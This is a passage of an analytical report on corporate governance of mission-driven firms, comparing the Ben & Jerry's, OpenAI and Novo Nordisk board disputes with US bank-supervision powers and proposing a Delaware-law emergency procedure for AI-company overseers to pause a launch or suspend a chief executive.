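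Ben & Jerry's had several of these protections at once. Unilever got around the board's authority over the brand by selling the Israeli business. The nine seats were harder to get around, and for years Unilever faced directors who kept their political positions and sued it. Van den Hoek's evidence is therefore mostly about the survival of an independent board, which still failed to stop the sales in the West Bank.

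She also expected the board to keep control after the spin-off, but it lost control within weeks. If the court upholds Magnum's bylaws, drafters will have to protect the rules on who may serve as well as the right to choose directors. Otherwise an owner can empty a board without formally dismissing anyone.

### How much can three companies show?

Three companies are enough to show that double trouble is possible, but too few to show how likely it is. Both companies that Fried and Reiter classify as having no override had a crisis. Even if the chance of a crisis were only 30 per cent at each company, both would have one 9 per cent of the time. The risk looks lower when measured by year. Ben & Jerry's had a board with no override for about 25 years and OpenAI has combined one with outside investors for about seven, which makes about one crisis every 16 years.

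This count also has no comparison group. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to investors. They are probably right, but such directors cause other disasters, which the count leaves out. It also leaves out quiet successes, such as the Waterbury plant and the two model delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained without a public fight.

The evidence of financial harm is weaker than the $10 billion suggests. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement on Israel. Fried and Reiter cite a news report for the fall in its shares, but the report's headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. The headline they cite for Jope's departure mentions a "GSK debacle" before Peltz's arrival.

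Gioino puts the loss higher, at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, but a longer period leaves more room for other causes. She says the state funds held almost $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of a company then worth about $150 billion. The dispute surely cost Unilever something in lawsuits and lost business, but these figures don't show how much. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

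The loss to OpenAI's investors never happened. The delayed share sale went ahead, and two years later the value of the foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion. The harm to the mission is uncertain. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI may well have become less safe, and nobody knows what the company would have done if the directors had kept Altman and stayed on the board.

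Investor loss would be a poor measure of failure even if the figures were exact. If a halt costs shareholders $1 billion but prevents $5 billion of damage to the public, the overseers have done their job, yet a study of share prices would show only the loss. Fried and Reiter avoid this mistake by also requiring harm to the mission.

They judge that harm by the overseers' own understanding of the mission, so overseers with a foolish aim would pass the test if they achieved it. Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors of Ben & Jerry's had strayed from the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and ingredients. The articles required that mission to be nonpartisan, but they also referred to eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the directors could argue that they had kept to it. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity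 is at least as vague. Anyone who can overrule the overseers for betraying a mission like that has almost as much discretion as the overseers.

### Too much power or too little?

The two kinds of harm at Ben & Jerry's had different causes. The board could force an announcement that Unilever opposed, which hurt Unilever's investors. But Unilever controlled the chief executive and could sell the Israeli business, so the board couldn't carry out its decision, and the mission suffered.

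With less power, the directors could not have started the dispute. If they had also held a firm veto over the sale of the brand's assets, they might have ended Zinger's sales, probably at a higher cost to Unilever. OpenAI's directors also had enough power to start a dispute but not to win it. They could lawfully dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the staff.

The mission's defeat at Ben & Jerry's was also only partial. Zinger did not receive the English-language trademarks. In the settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers, though the board later accused it of breaking those promises. The directors' main loss was that they could no longer stop the sales later by refusing consent to renew Zinger's licence.

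An override can prevent both of these problems by discouraging overseers from starting a fight they would lose. If they start one anyway, the override makes them more likely to lose. It also discourages overseers from starting a fight when they are right.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an override stops 80 per cent of mistaken dismissals and 30 per cent of justified ones before they take effect, so that the reversal itself does no harm. With the earlier values, a mistaken dismissal does harm of 20 and a justified one is worth 10. The override then does more good than harm unless more than about 84 per cent of dismissals are justified. If a justified dismissal instead prevents a harm of 90, that threshold falls to about 37 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a clause that suits an ice-cream maker may not suit an AI company.

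Fried and Reiter answer that investors would hold back in a real emergency, but this assumes that investors could recognise one. In the water-utility example, they would see a delayed launch, a falling valuation and a chief executive who denied hiding anything. They would know even less about the failed test than the overseers did.

### Foundations that control companies

Fried and Reiter exclude two large listed companies whose controllers also choose their own successors. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80 per cent of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate maker. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds medical research and other causes, controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Both the trust and the foundation need the companies' profits for their own work, so Fried and Reiter expect no severe conflict with other investors. They also exclude Bosch, Mozilla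 and Patagonia, because they have no outside investors to override.

Excluding these companies is right if the question is whether overseers will sacrifice profit wisely. But Novo Nordisk's foundation, which answers to no shareholder, replaced the company's leaders in 2025 without breaking up the company. That is useful evidence on whether such overseers can do this.

Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024 as Eli Lilly, its American rival, overtook it in obesity drugs. The company announced in May 2025 that its chief executive would leave, and a successor took over in August. On 21 October it announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would also leave. They had proposed adding some new expertise while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted broader change. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run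 the company, said the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. On 14 November shareholders elected him chair of the company, along with a largely new board.

The company kept running, and there was no revolt like the one at OpenAI. The foundation held about 77 per cent of the votes with only about 28 per cent of the capital, so the result was never in doubt. It had an experienced chair ready, and no competitor was offering to hire the whole workforce. Other shareholders had lost so much money that they had little reason to defend the old board. The case shows that self-appointed overseers can make a removal hold when they act for commercial reasons, but not that they could do so to stop a profitable product.

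Studies of foundation-owned companies are reassuring about their business performance. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than other Danish companies. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) studied 113 Danish companies and found that those with more distance between the foundation's managers and the company's performed better. OpenAI has little of this distance, since almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

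Fewer dismissals could mean patience or neglect, and founders may be more likely to leave a business to a foundation if it is already sound. Most of these foundations also depend on dividends, as Novo Nordisk's does. The studies weaken the idea that a company needs profit-seeking owners to perform well, but they provide little evidence about overseers whose mission could require giving up most of the profit.

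### Who could hold an override?

Each possible holder would correct some mistakes and block some justified interventions.

| Holder | Overseers' mistake it could correct | Justified intervention it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Ruining the company for a cause outside its mission | A long halt that protects the public at shareholders' expense |
| Founders | Abandoning the purpose for which they set up the company | Dismissing a founder who hid a failed test |
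| Employees | Dismissing a leader on claims that colleagues know to be false | A dismissal or halt that delays a share sale |
| Courts | Voting unlawfully, with a conflict of interest or without informing themselves | An urgent dismissal that a judge suspends while studying the case |
| Attorney general | Neglecting the public mission, including by doing nothing | An intervention that is unpopular with voters |

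Investors are well placed to notice waste but not to judge a safety test. How quickly they could override the overseers also depends on who owns the company. Unilever, as the sole shareholder of Ben & Jerry's, could have done it in a day. At a listed company with thousands of shareholders, collecting a supermajority might take months, which would give overseers time to explain a halt.

Founders often know the mission best, and some would accept lower returns for it. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's founders could have used their shares to stop other investors from reaching the required supermajority. But founders often run the company too, so giving them an override nearly exempts them from dismissal. Anthropic's founders and employees now reportedly hold its override together, so it no longer gives outside investors the protection that Fried and Reiter recommended.

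Employees know the most about how a chief executive behaves, but the value of their shares may depend on the launch. They also need a formal override less than the other groups that might hold it, since OpenAI's staff overruled the board without one.

Courts have no money at stake, but they are slow and look mainly at procedure. The judge in the Ben & Jerry's case took about seven weeks to refuse an injunction. If a court took that long in the water-utility example, the model would have been on sale for more than five weeks by the time it ruled. Delaware judges would rarely correct a public benefit corporation's decision that was lawful but unwise.

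An attorney general is the only holder in the table whose main job could include making passive overseers act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware might have that role under their agreements with OpenAI. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political influence to do it well.

The opposite danger is an official who intervenes too readily, as the Hershey case shows. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake in the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them because he feared for the local community, and the trustees abandoned the sale. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) estimates that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. That estimate doesn't count the benefit to the town of keeping its main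 employer.

Somebody needs the right to replace overseers who misuse their power for years, but that right doesn't have to include reversing an emergency decision. Ben & Jerry's announced the end of Zinger's licence more than 17 months before it was due to expire. If replacing the board had taken a year, the new directors could still have renewed the licence in time. The same process would be far too slow to reverse an emergency block on a dangerous launch nine days away.

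If OpenAI's board was wrong about Altman when it fired him, a slow override would not have helped, because the company might have collapsed within a week. A fast override would have had to rely on investors and employees who had not seen the evidence. The directors themselves would have had to catch such a mistake before voting, by checking Sutskever's memo and hearing Altman's answer.

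## How do bank supervisors take over a firm and keep it running?

Bank supervisors sometimes have to take a firm away from the people who run it, and the law gives them specific powers to do so. American officials closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on a Friday, removed its senior managers by Sunday and reopened it on Monday morning. Eight months later, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on a Friday, and by Monday almost the whole staff had threatened to leave.

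Bank supervisors also face a danger much like the one that defeated OpenAI's board. A bank promises depositors their money on demand but ties most of it up in loans and bonds. If many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell those assets at a loss, so anyone who expects a run has a reason to withdraw first. Employees may leave a company together for the same reason. Supervisors may start a run if they intervene visibly, but the bank's losses grow while they wait.

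Regulators can avoid alarming depositors by working in private, but this gives them less power over the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this tradeoff in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Informal actions, such as a letter in which a bank promises to fix its problems, stay confidential, but regulators cannot punish a bank that breaks its promise. Regulators can enforce formal orders, but they make those orders public.

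### Prompt corrective action

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused regulators of letting weak banks stay open too long. Congress responded in December 1991 with a procedure called prompt corrective action, now section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code. Regulators must sort insured banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Deposit Insurance Fund. The fund repays insured depositors and gets most of its money from levies on banks.

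eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions* gives the thresholds for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The risk-based ratio compares capital with assets weighted by their riskiness, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets.

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
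| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one forceful measure from a list |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Not used | Normally a receiver within 90 days |

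The table omits two narrower risk-based ratios and an extra leverage test for the largest banks. A bank must meet the minimum for every ratio to stay in the top two categories. A bank with a healthy risk-based ratio of 9 per cent but a leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent is therefore undercapitalised.

An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic and any company that controls the bank guarantees the plan, up to a limit. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business without special permission. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

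If capital falls further, or the bank fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure. It can order the bank to sell new shares, merge, shrink or stop a risky activity. It can also order the bank to hold a new election of directors or dismiss directors and senior executives. The statutory default is a share sale or merger, along with limits on interest rates and on dealings with affiliates, unless the regulator decides that these would not help. The bank needs written approval before it pays senior executives a bonus or raises their pay.

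Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, or a conservator who runs the bank while trying to save it. The regulator may choose another course only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a recovering bank that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

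A regulator can also act on problems other than capital. After giving notice and the chance of a hearing, it may treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, but it cannot treat the bank as critically undercapitalised. The regulator can choose whether to use this power, whereas it has duties to act as a bank's capital falls.

### Dismissing the managers

The dismissal power applies to directors and senior executives who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised, so a manager hired shortly before that point to repair the damage is exempt. The regulator doesn't have to prove misconduct to use it. A separate power, under section 1818 of the same title, lets the regulator remove people for misconduct and ban them from banking.

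A dismissed executive has 10 days to petition for reinstatement. The agency must hear him within 30 days of the petition, unless he asks for more time. It must decide within 60 days of the hearing, so he gets an answer within about 100 days of his dismissal. The bank doesn't have to keep him in the meantime. To be reinstated, he must prove that keeping him would materially strengthen the bank's ability to restore its capital or, if the agency acted on an unsafe practice, to correct that practice.

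This arrangement separates the need for speed from the need for a fair hearing, which OpenAI's directors never managed to do. But it can put the burden of proof on the executive because he is dismissed over the bank's condition. Making him prove his innocence would be much harder to justify if he were dismissed for lying about a test.

### Receivers, bridge banks and contracts

In a receivership, the FDIC takes over the rights of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, so nobody can call a board meeting to reverse the takeover. Courts generally may not restrain the FDIC's work as receiver. The FDIC usually sells the bank to a healthier one, often in a deal arranged in secret before the closure.

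When no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a chartered national bank with a board that the FDIC appoints (FDIC, 2023). The bridge bank takes over the failed bank's deposits, buys some of its assets and keeps serving customers until the FDIC can find a lasting solution. The old shareholders keep only a claim on whatever is left after creditors are paid, which is usually nothing.

A bridge bank also needs to keep the failed bank's suppliers, but many commercial contracts let a supplier withdraw if its customer becomes insolvent. A bank that lost its payment software over a weekend could not open on Monday. Section 1821(e) of title 12 lets the FDIC, as receiver, enforce most contracts despite such clauses, and for 90 days the other side generally cannot terminate without the FDIC's consent. The stay is much shorter for derivatives and similar financial contracts, whose value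 can change by the hour. It normally lasts until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day. If the FDIC moves the contracts to a bridge bank and gives notice by then, the other side cannot use the receivership as grounds to terminate. The FDIC may also drop contracts it considers burdensome.

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banking groups have also had to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for an orderly wind-down. A plan lists which parts of the group hold which contracts, what services they share, which staff are essential and who might buy the pieces. The group has to prepare this information in advance because outsiders taking over on a Friday night could not gather it by Monday.

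Written arrangements can still fail when they are needed. The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of SVB's collapse found that the bank had a plan for raising emergency cash but could not carry it out. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility, and it did not have the necessary collateral and procedures in place. According to the Federal Reserve, better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

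### Silicon Valley Bank, from Friday to Monday

SVB served technology and life sciences companies, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital.

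The announcement was meant to strengthen the bank, but the next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, which would have brought the total to about 85 per cent of all deposits. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors withdrew an estimated $19 billion over 16 days.

California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency (S&P Global, 2023), and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The news was public by 12:25 p.m., when Calculated Risk (2023) posted the FDIC's notice. The public had no warning because officials never announce a closure in advance, as Silicon Valley Bridge Bank (2023) explained in a letter.

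The FDIC's first plan fully protected only insured deposits. It created a temporary bank to hold them and promised customers access by Monday morning. Customers with uninsured deposits would get an advance payment within a week and a certificate for the rest, whose value would depend on how much SVB's assets sold for (FDIC, 2023).

On Sunday the government changed course and approved a systemic risk exception, which allows wider protection when a failure threatens the financial system. It announced that every depositor would have full access to their money the next day, that senior management had been removed, and that shareholders and certain unsecured creditors would not be protected.

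The bridge bank opened on Monday morning, less than three days after the closure. It held all the deposits and nearly all the assets. Online banking, cards and cheques worked as before, and borrowers were told to keep making their payments. The FDIC also moved the derivatives and similar contracts that day. It appointed a chief executive from outside SVB, Tim Mayopoulos, who had previously run the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

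Reuters reported that the FDIC had offered staff 45 days of employment at one and a half times their salary over the weekend. The premium gave them a reason to come to work on Monday for a bank that might not exist by the summer, and it didn't depend on how many colleagues stayed.

On Tuesday the FDIC (2023) reminded suppliers that the bridge bank now held their contracts and would pay on time, and that they were legally bound to keep performing them. Mayopoulos meanwhile asked customers to bring their money back, telling them that deposits at the bank were "among the safest of any bank or institution in the country" (PYMNTS, *Silicon Valley Bridge Bank CEO Invites Depositors to Return*). On 26 March First Citizens Bank agreed to take over the deposits and loans. Depositors lost nothing, according to the FDIC (2024).

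At the end of March the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion (GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024)). Other banks paid a special levy to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The guarantee probably did more than anything else to stop the run, because a customer whose whole balance is safe has little reason to care who manages the bank. We therefore can't tell from this case how well a new chief executive, binding contracts and extra pay would have worked without the guarantee.

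### Did fixed triggers make supervisors act sooner?

Prompt corrective action was supposed to stop regulators from waiting to act. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards and found that in 37 cases regulators could and should have taken stronger action. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available, although regulators may have chosen those measures for banks they thought they could save.

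The financial crisis was the first severe test. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30, about one in twenty, were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the problem list.

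Another 25 banks failed without triggering the process. Their failures cost the fund a median of 29.1 per cent of their assets, compared with 27.7 per cent for the banks that had gone through the process. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures may understate what the triggers achieve, because they compare only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold more capital than required so that they never enter the process, and the figures leave out banks that stay healthy for this reason. Officials also valued the 90-day deadline, which gives possible buyers time to inspect a bank and leads to higher bids. But nearly half the banks that failed after going through the process did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised.

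The main weakness is that a bank's capital falls late, because borrowers stop paying long before the bank records the full loss. In the third quarter of 2007, troubled loans already made up 2.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 0.8 per cent at healthy banks.

Regulators often knew about the problems and still did nothing forceful, so better measures would not have been enough. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 per cent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing. Those banks failed a median of 631 days after being listed. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital triggered the process.

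Supervisors also found problems at SVB but were slow to act on them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors told it in November 2021 that its management of liquidity (ready cash) was below expectations, but they kept rating its liquidity satisfactory. In August 2022 they downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and began an informal enforcement action, which they were still drafting when the bank failed more than seven months later. In their last full assessment, they gave its capital the highest available rating, partly because accounting rules let SVB leave losses on its bonds out of its capital until it sold them.

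In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure, the Federal Reserve called its own supervision "too deliberative". It found that supervisors kept gathering evidence while they sought consensus, and that earlier policy changes had raised the burden of proof on them and made them slower to escalate. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the review in under seven weeks, and the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, oversaw it. He had reason to blame policies that predated him, but the review also harshly criticizes delays that continued after he took office. Other supervisors were slow too. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, and the FDIC did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed (ABA Banking Journal (2023)).

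SVB's own limits worked no better. Its board had set a limit on long-term interest rate risk, which the bank had exceeded on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by changing their assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. A trigger is weak if the managers it is meant to restrain can change how the bank measures the risk.

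GAO has argued since 1991 for triggers tied to unsafe practices as well as capital. Regulators raised some of the capital thresholds in 2013 but added no other triggers. GAO repeated the proposal to Congress in 2024, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026, Fed staff told GAO they were still evaluating their rules on when to escalate.

The wording of such rules matters. In 2023 the FDIC began requiring examiners to consider escalating a problem that a bank had left uncorrected through a full examination cycle. Had that rule been in force earlier, examiners would have had to consider stronger action against Signature as early as 2019, but they could have complied every year without taking any. FDIC officials later told GAO that they intended to expect examiners to escalate such problems, not just consider doing so.

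Regulators have good reason to hesitate, because early warnings are often wrong. GAO built a statistical model from signs such as bad loans, low earnings and unstable funding. In early 2008, the banks that would later fail without triggering the process had an average estimated 20 per cent chance of failing within a year, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks. If the estimates were accurate, a regulator who closed every bank with a 20 per cent risk would have closed four that would have survived the year for each one that failed. Such an estimate, like a single warning about an AI model, justifies an inquiry or a limit on growth, but not closure.

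### What a company's overseers can borrow

The duty to respond is probably more useful to an AI company's overseers than the capital ratio. A rule that obliges them to take a small step early, such as ordering a second test, makes months of deliberation less likely. It can also protect them from pressure to delay. Regulators told GAO that the statute helped state officials close critically weak banks when others were pressing them to wait. Overseers would need several triggers, because a single measure can miss the danger, and executives should not control how the company calculates any of them.

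A successor should also be ready before the chief executive goes. Mayopoulos had no obligations to SVB's former managers, whereas OpenAI's first interim chief executive was a colleague of Altman's who soon tried to bring him back. An outsider would have a harder job at an AI company, however. Mayopoulos had to reassure customers until the FDIC found a buyer, but the head of an AI company also has to persuade researchers that their work has a future there.

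An AI company can partly protect the continuity of its contracts itself. Dismissing a chief executive doesn't change the company's legal identity, so its contracts normally continue. The company can also negotiate for suppliers to give up any right to leave because of a change in management, and it can set aside money for a temporary pay guarantee like the FDIC's. It has to make these arrangements beforehand, because overseers have no statute that would bind an unwilling supplier for 90 days.

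Trustees also have no insurance fund. The government stopped SVB's run by guaranteeing the deposits that customers feared losing. Employees of an AI company would instead fear losing the value of their shares, which no trustee can guarantee. Trustees cannot set aside the old shareholders and directors as the FDIC can, and they usually have to work with both after the dismissal.

AI overseers lack a measurable ratio like the one bank supervisors use, but this is a smaller handicap than it seems because the ratio gave no useful warning at SVB. Still, without a number at which everyone agrees that the managers must be removed, AI overseers will have to defend their judgment in public while the staff decide whether to believe them.

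The hardest difference to overcome between a bank and an AI company is in what each owns. SVB still had its loans and bonds on Monday, whatever its staff thought of the new chief executive, and the FDIC could sign them over to another bank. An AI company can keep its models and computers in the same way, but its researchers can resign, and no receiver could order them to work for someone else.

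## What would a workable emergency procedure contain?

Because researchers can resign, the overseers of an AI company need a procedure that gives staff, suppliers and investors reasons to carry on during an investigation. The procedure below combines parts that companies, regulators and courts have tried separately, and fits them to Delaware law. No company appears to have tested the whole procedure, and parts that work on their own may interfere with each other.

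### Promises that outlast a board

An emergency clause does little good if the chief executive's allies can repeal it as soon as they hear of the emergency. A board resolution gives almost no protection, because a later majority of directors can cancel it. Shareholders can always amend the bylaws, and directors can too if the charter lets them. Amending the charter normally requires the approval of both directors and shareholders, and a class of shares generally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights. A power attached to a share that the overseers hold is therefore the hardest to take away.

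It used to be unclear whether such terms would be valid in a contract, but the law has changed since 2024. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had signed an agreement that required its founder's approval before the board could take any of 18 kinds of action. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that these approval rights were void because they intruded on the board's power under section 141(a) to manage the company.

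The state legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware *General Corporation Law*. Since August 2024, it has let a company sign a contract with a current or prospective shareholder that forbids certain actions, requires someone's consent for them, or commits the board to act. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed the *Moelis* decision, but only because the pension fund had waited about nine years to sue. The court held that the approval rights were at worst voidable, meaning effective until a court sets them aside, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the rights were valid.

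A trust that holds even one share can now sign such a contract and enforce it against later boards. A panel of evaluators that owns no shares cannot sign one, but the contract can require the company to seek the panel's consent.

Founders can use the same statute to protect the person the overseers want to remove. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) describes an insurance company whose founders and other early owners could veto the hiring or dismissal of the chief executive as long as they held a tenth of the shares. A shareholder sued before the statute changed. In the settlement, the early owners gave up that veto and let the board override their remaining vetoes when its legal duties required it. Anyone suing over a newer contract would lack the main argument behind this settlement.

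The charter of an AI company should therefore rule out such vetoes by stating that no contract may make the suspension of an executive depend on anyone's consent. Section 122(18) makes a contract term unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, but a veto does not conflict with the charter merely because the charter gives the board power to take the action it blocks.

An old clause is safer from legal challenge than a new one. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make it harder for shareholders to challenge the wording of a governance contract. They can probably still challenge how someone uses it. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (2026), a challenge of this kind failed partly because nobody had yet exercised the rights in dispute. The first real suspension could therefore end up in court however old the clause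 is.

### From a warning to a vote

A trigger requires the overseers to open an inquiry, so they don't spend several of their nine days debating whether to open one. Under section 102(d) of the Delaware Code, a charter term can depend on outside events, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the charter clearly states how those events affect the term. A charter could require an inquiry when an evaluator reports obstruction, when a test is missing from the list that the head of safety signs, or when an employee reports concealment and can identify the test.

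Executives can game a published trigger for an inquiry. If an inquiry begins at a failure rate of 1 per cent, a team under pressure may choose easier tests until it measures 0.9 per cent. The company can reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of trigger but leaving the exact tests to the evaluators and overseers. Any two overseers should also be able to open an inquiry for a reason nobody foresaw. Since they might do so out of a grudge, a trigger should never lead automatically to anything more serious than an inquiry.

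The overseers should agree on a standard of evidence before they know which side it will hurt. Suppose the company claims that a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts, and an engineer reports one failure in twenty. An evaluator makes 100 attempts to get past it. The chance that at least two succeed is about 96 per cent if the engineer is right and about 0.5 per cent if the company is right. The overseers can therefore settle the dispute within a day if they have agreed that two successes confirm the danger. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and rewording one request 100 times is closer to making a single attempt.

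An executive who controls the documents needed to prove concealment can keep the overseers from meeting any fixed standard of proof by withholding them. The procedure could treat a refusal to hand over records within 12 hours as enough to justify temporary measures, but never dismissal.

The severity of the measures should match the strength of the evidence. A credible report justifies preserving the records and holding the release for two weeks. A confirmed danger and written evidence of concealment justify suspending the executive on full pay for 30 days. Dismissal should wait for a full investigation, as it did at Market Basket. The chief executive's employment contract should provide that a paid suspension is not a breach and does not entitle him to severance. However, suspension gives an executive a month to organise his return. Overseers may also use a mild measure too freely, so they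 should be able to renew it only once.

The vote is where the chief executive's allies can cause the most trouble, by staying away or forcing a tie. Section 141 of the Delaware Code offers three ways around them:

- The charter can create an emergency committee of disinterested directors. Such a committee may use nearly all the board's powers, and the few exceptions do not include suspending an officer. It can act without a meeting if all its members sign, and because the chief executive is not a member, nobody has to ask for his signature.
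- The charter can give some directors extra votes. On a board of seven, three directors with two votes each would cast six of the ten votes. The statute counts majorities in votes when directors' votes are unequal, so those three could probably form a quorum too.
- The charter can give one of the board's powers to somebody else. A trust could then suspend a chief executive itself, without needing a majority of directors.

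Trustees who use a board power in this way also take on its duties. Section 102(b)(7) lets the charter protect them, as it can protect directors, from paying damages for an honest mistake. All three arrangements let a few people stop a company because they misread the situation, so more severe measures should require more votes. With five overseers, a halt might require three votes and a suspension four.

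Directors can also sign a consent that takes effect if a specified event happens within 60 days. A board may want one in place before a risky launch, but the directors would be voting before the relevant evidence exists.

Delaware law requires less warning to a chief executive before dismissal than many directors might fear. In November 2012 the board of Allegro, a Texas software company, dismissed its founder, Eldon Klaassen, at a regular meeting. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* recounts that he stayed on as a director and agreed to join two committees, but by mid-2013 was arguing that his removal was invalid. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), Justice Jacobs of the Delaware Supreme Court held that the removal was at most voidable and that Klaassen had lost the right to challenge it. Posgate's *Baker Botts Prevails in Critical Delaware Supreme Court Case* (2014) reads the decision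 as allowing a board to dismiss a chief executive at a regular meeting without telling him of the vote beforehand.

In an emergency, the directors will usually have to call a special meeting, and they must follow the bylaws on notice. Laster discusses a company that gave two days' notice when its bylaws required ten, which left the meeting's decisions open to challenge. The bylaws should let the emergency committee meet within a few hours. The committee should still hear the chief executive before it suspends him, because catching an obvious mistake is worth an hour's delay.

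### Keeping the company together

Someone has to be in charge as soon as the chief executive is suspended. Section 142(e) lets the bylaws settle how the company fills a vacant office, but a suspended chief executive still holds the office, so the bylaws should cover absence as well. Section 110 allows a board to set lines of succession for an emergency, but the emergency must be an attack, a nuclear disaster, an epidemic or a similar event, and a concealed test is unlikely to qualify.

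A named successor can become a rival to the chief executive. Because she gains if he is removed, colleagues may suspect her of encouraging complaints, and he may keep her out of important meetings. The overseers could instead hold a confidential list of two or three people and bar whoever serves from taking the job permanently. The bar removes her motive but also makes her easier for staff to ignore. Everyone on the list should agree in advance to serve even if the chief executive objects. OpenAI's board seems never to have settled this with Murati.

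Four cases give some idea of how interim leaders fare after a forced departure.

| Company | Interim leader | Did the removal hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Allegro, 2012 | A director whom the founder had put on the board | Yes, despite a lawsuit |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | An outsider the FDIC chose | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A senior colleague, then an outsider | No |
| Market Basket, 2025 | The chief financial officer | Yes, despite a lawsuit |

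Insiders and outsiders both succeeded as replacements, but four well-known cases cannot give a success rate, and the cases also differed in other ways. Who is prepared to back the successor may matter more than who is chosen. The government backed the new head of the bank, and the controlling shareholders backed Market Basket's board. OpenAI's board had neither kind of support, and it was the only one that faced an offer to hire the whole staff.

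Investors also react to who is appointed. In September 2022 Goosehead made its founders' thirty-year-old son chief financial officer, and its shares fell by more than 21 per cent in a day, reducing its market value by over $243 million. Laster takes this account from the shareholder's complaint, and few companies would choose such a provocative candidate. A listed AI company would still do well to pick someone its investors already know.

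The overseers should make their first statement to staff within an hour or two of the suspension. It should give the result of the repeated test, what they found in the records, what they don't yet know, and the date of the next announcement. OpenAI's employees had none of this for three days. A detailed statement may expose the employee who raised the alarm or repeat a false claim about the executive, so the overseers should publish only what they and their evaluator have checked themselves.

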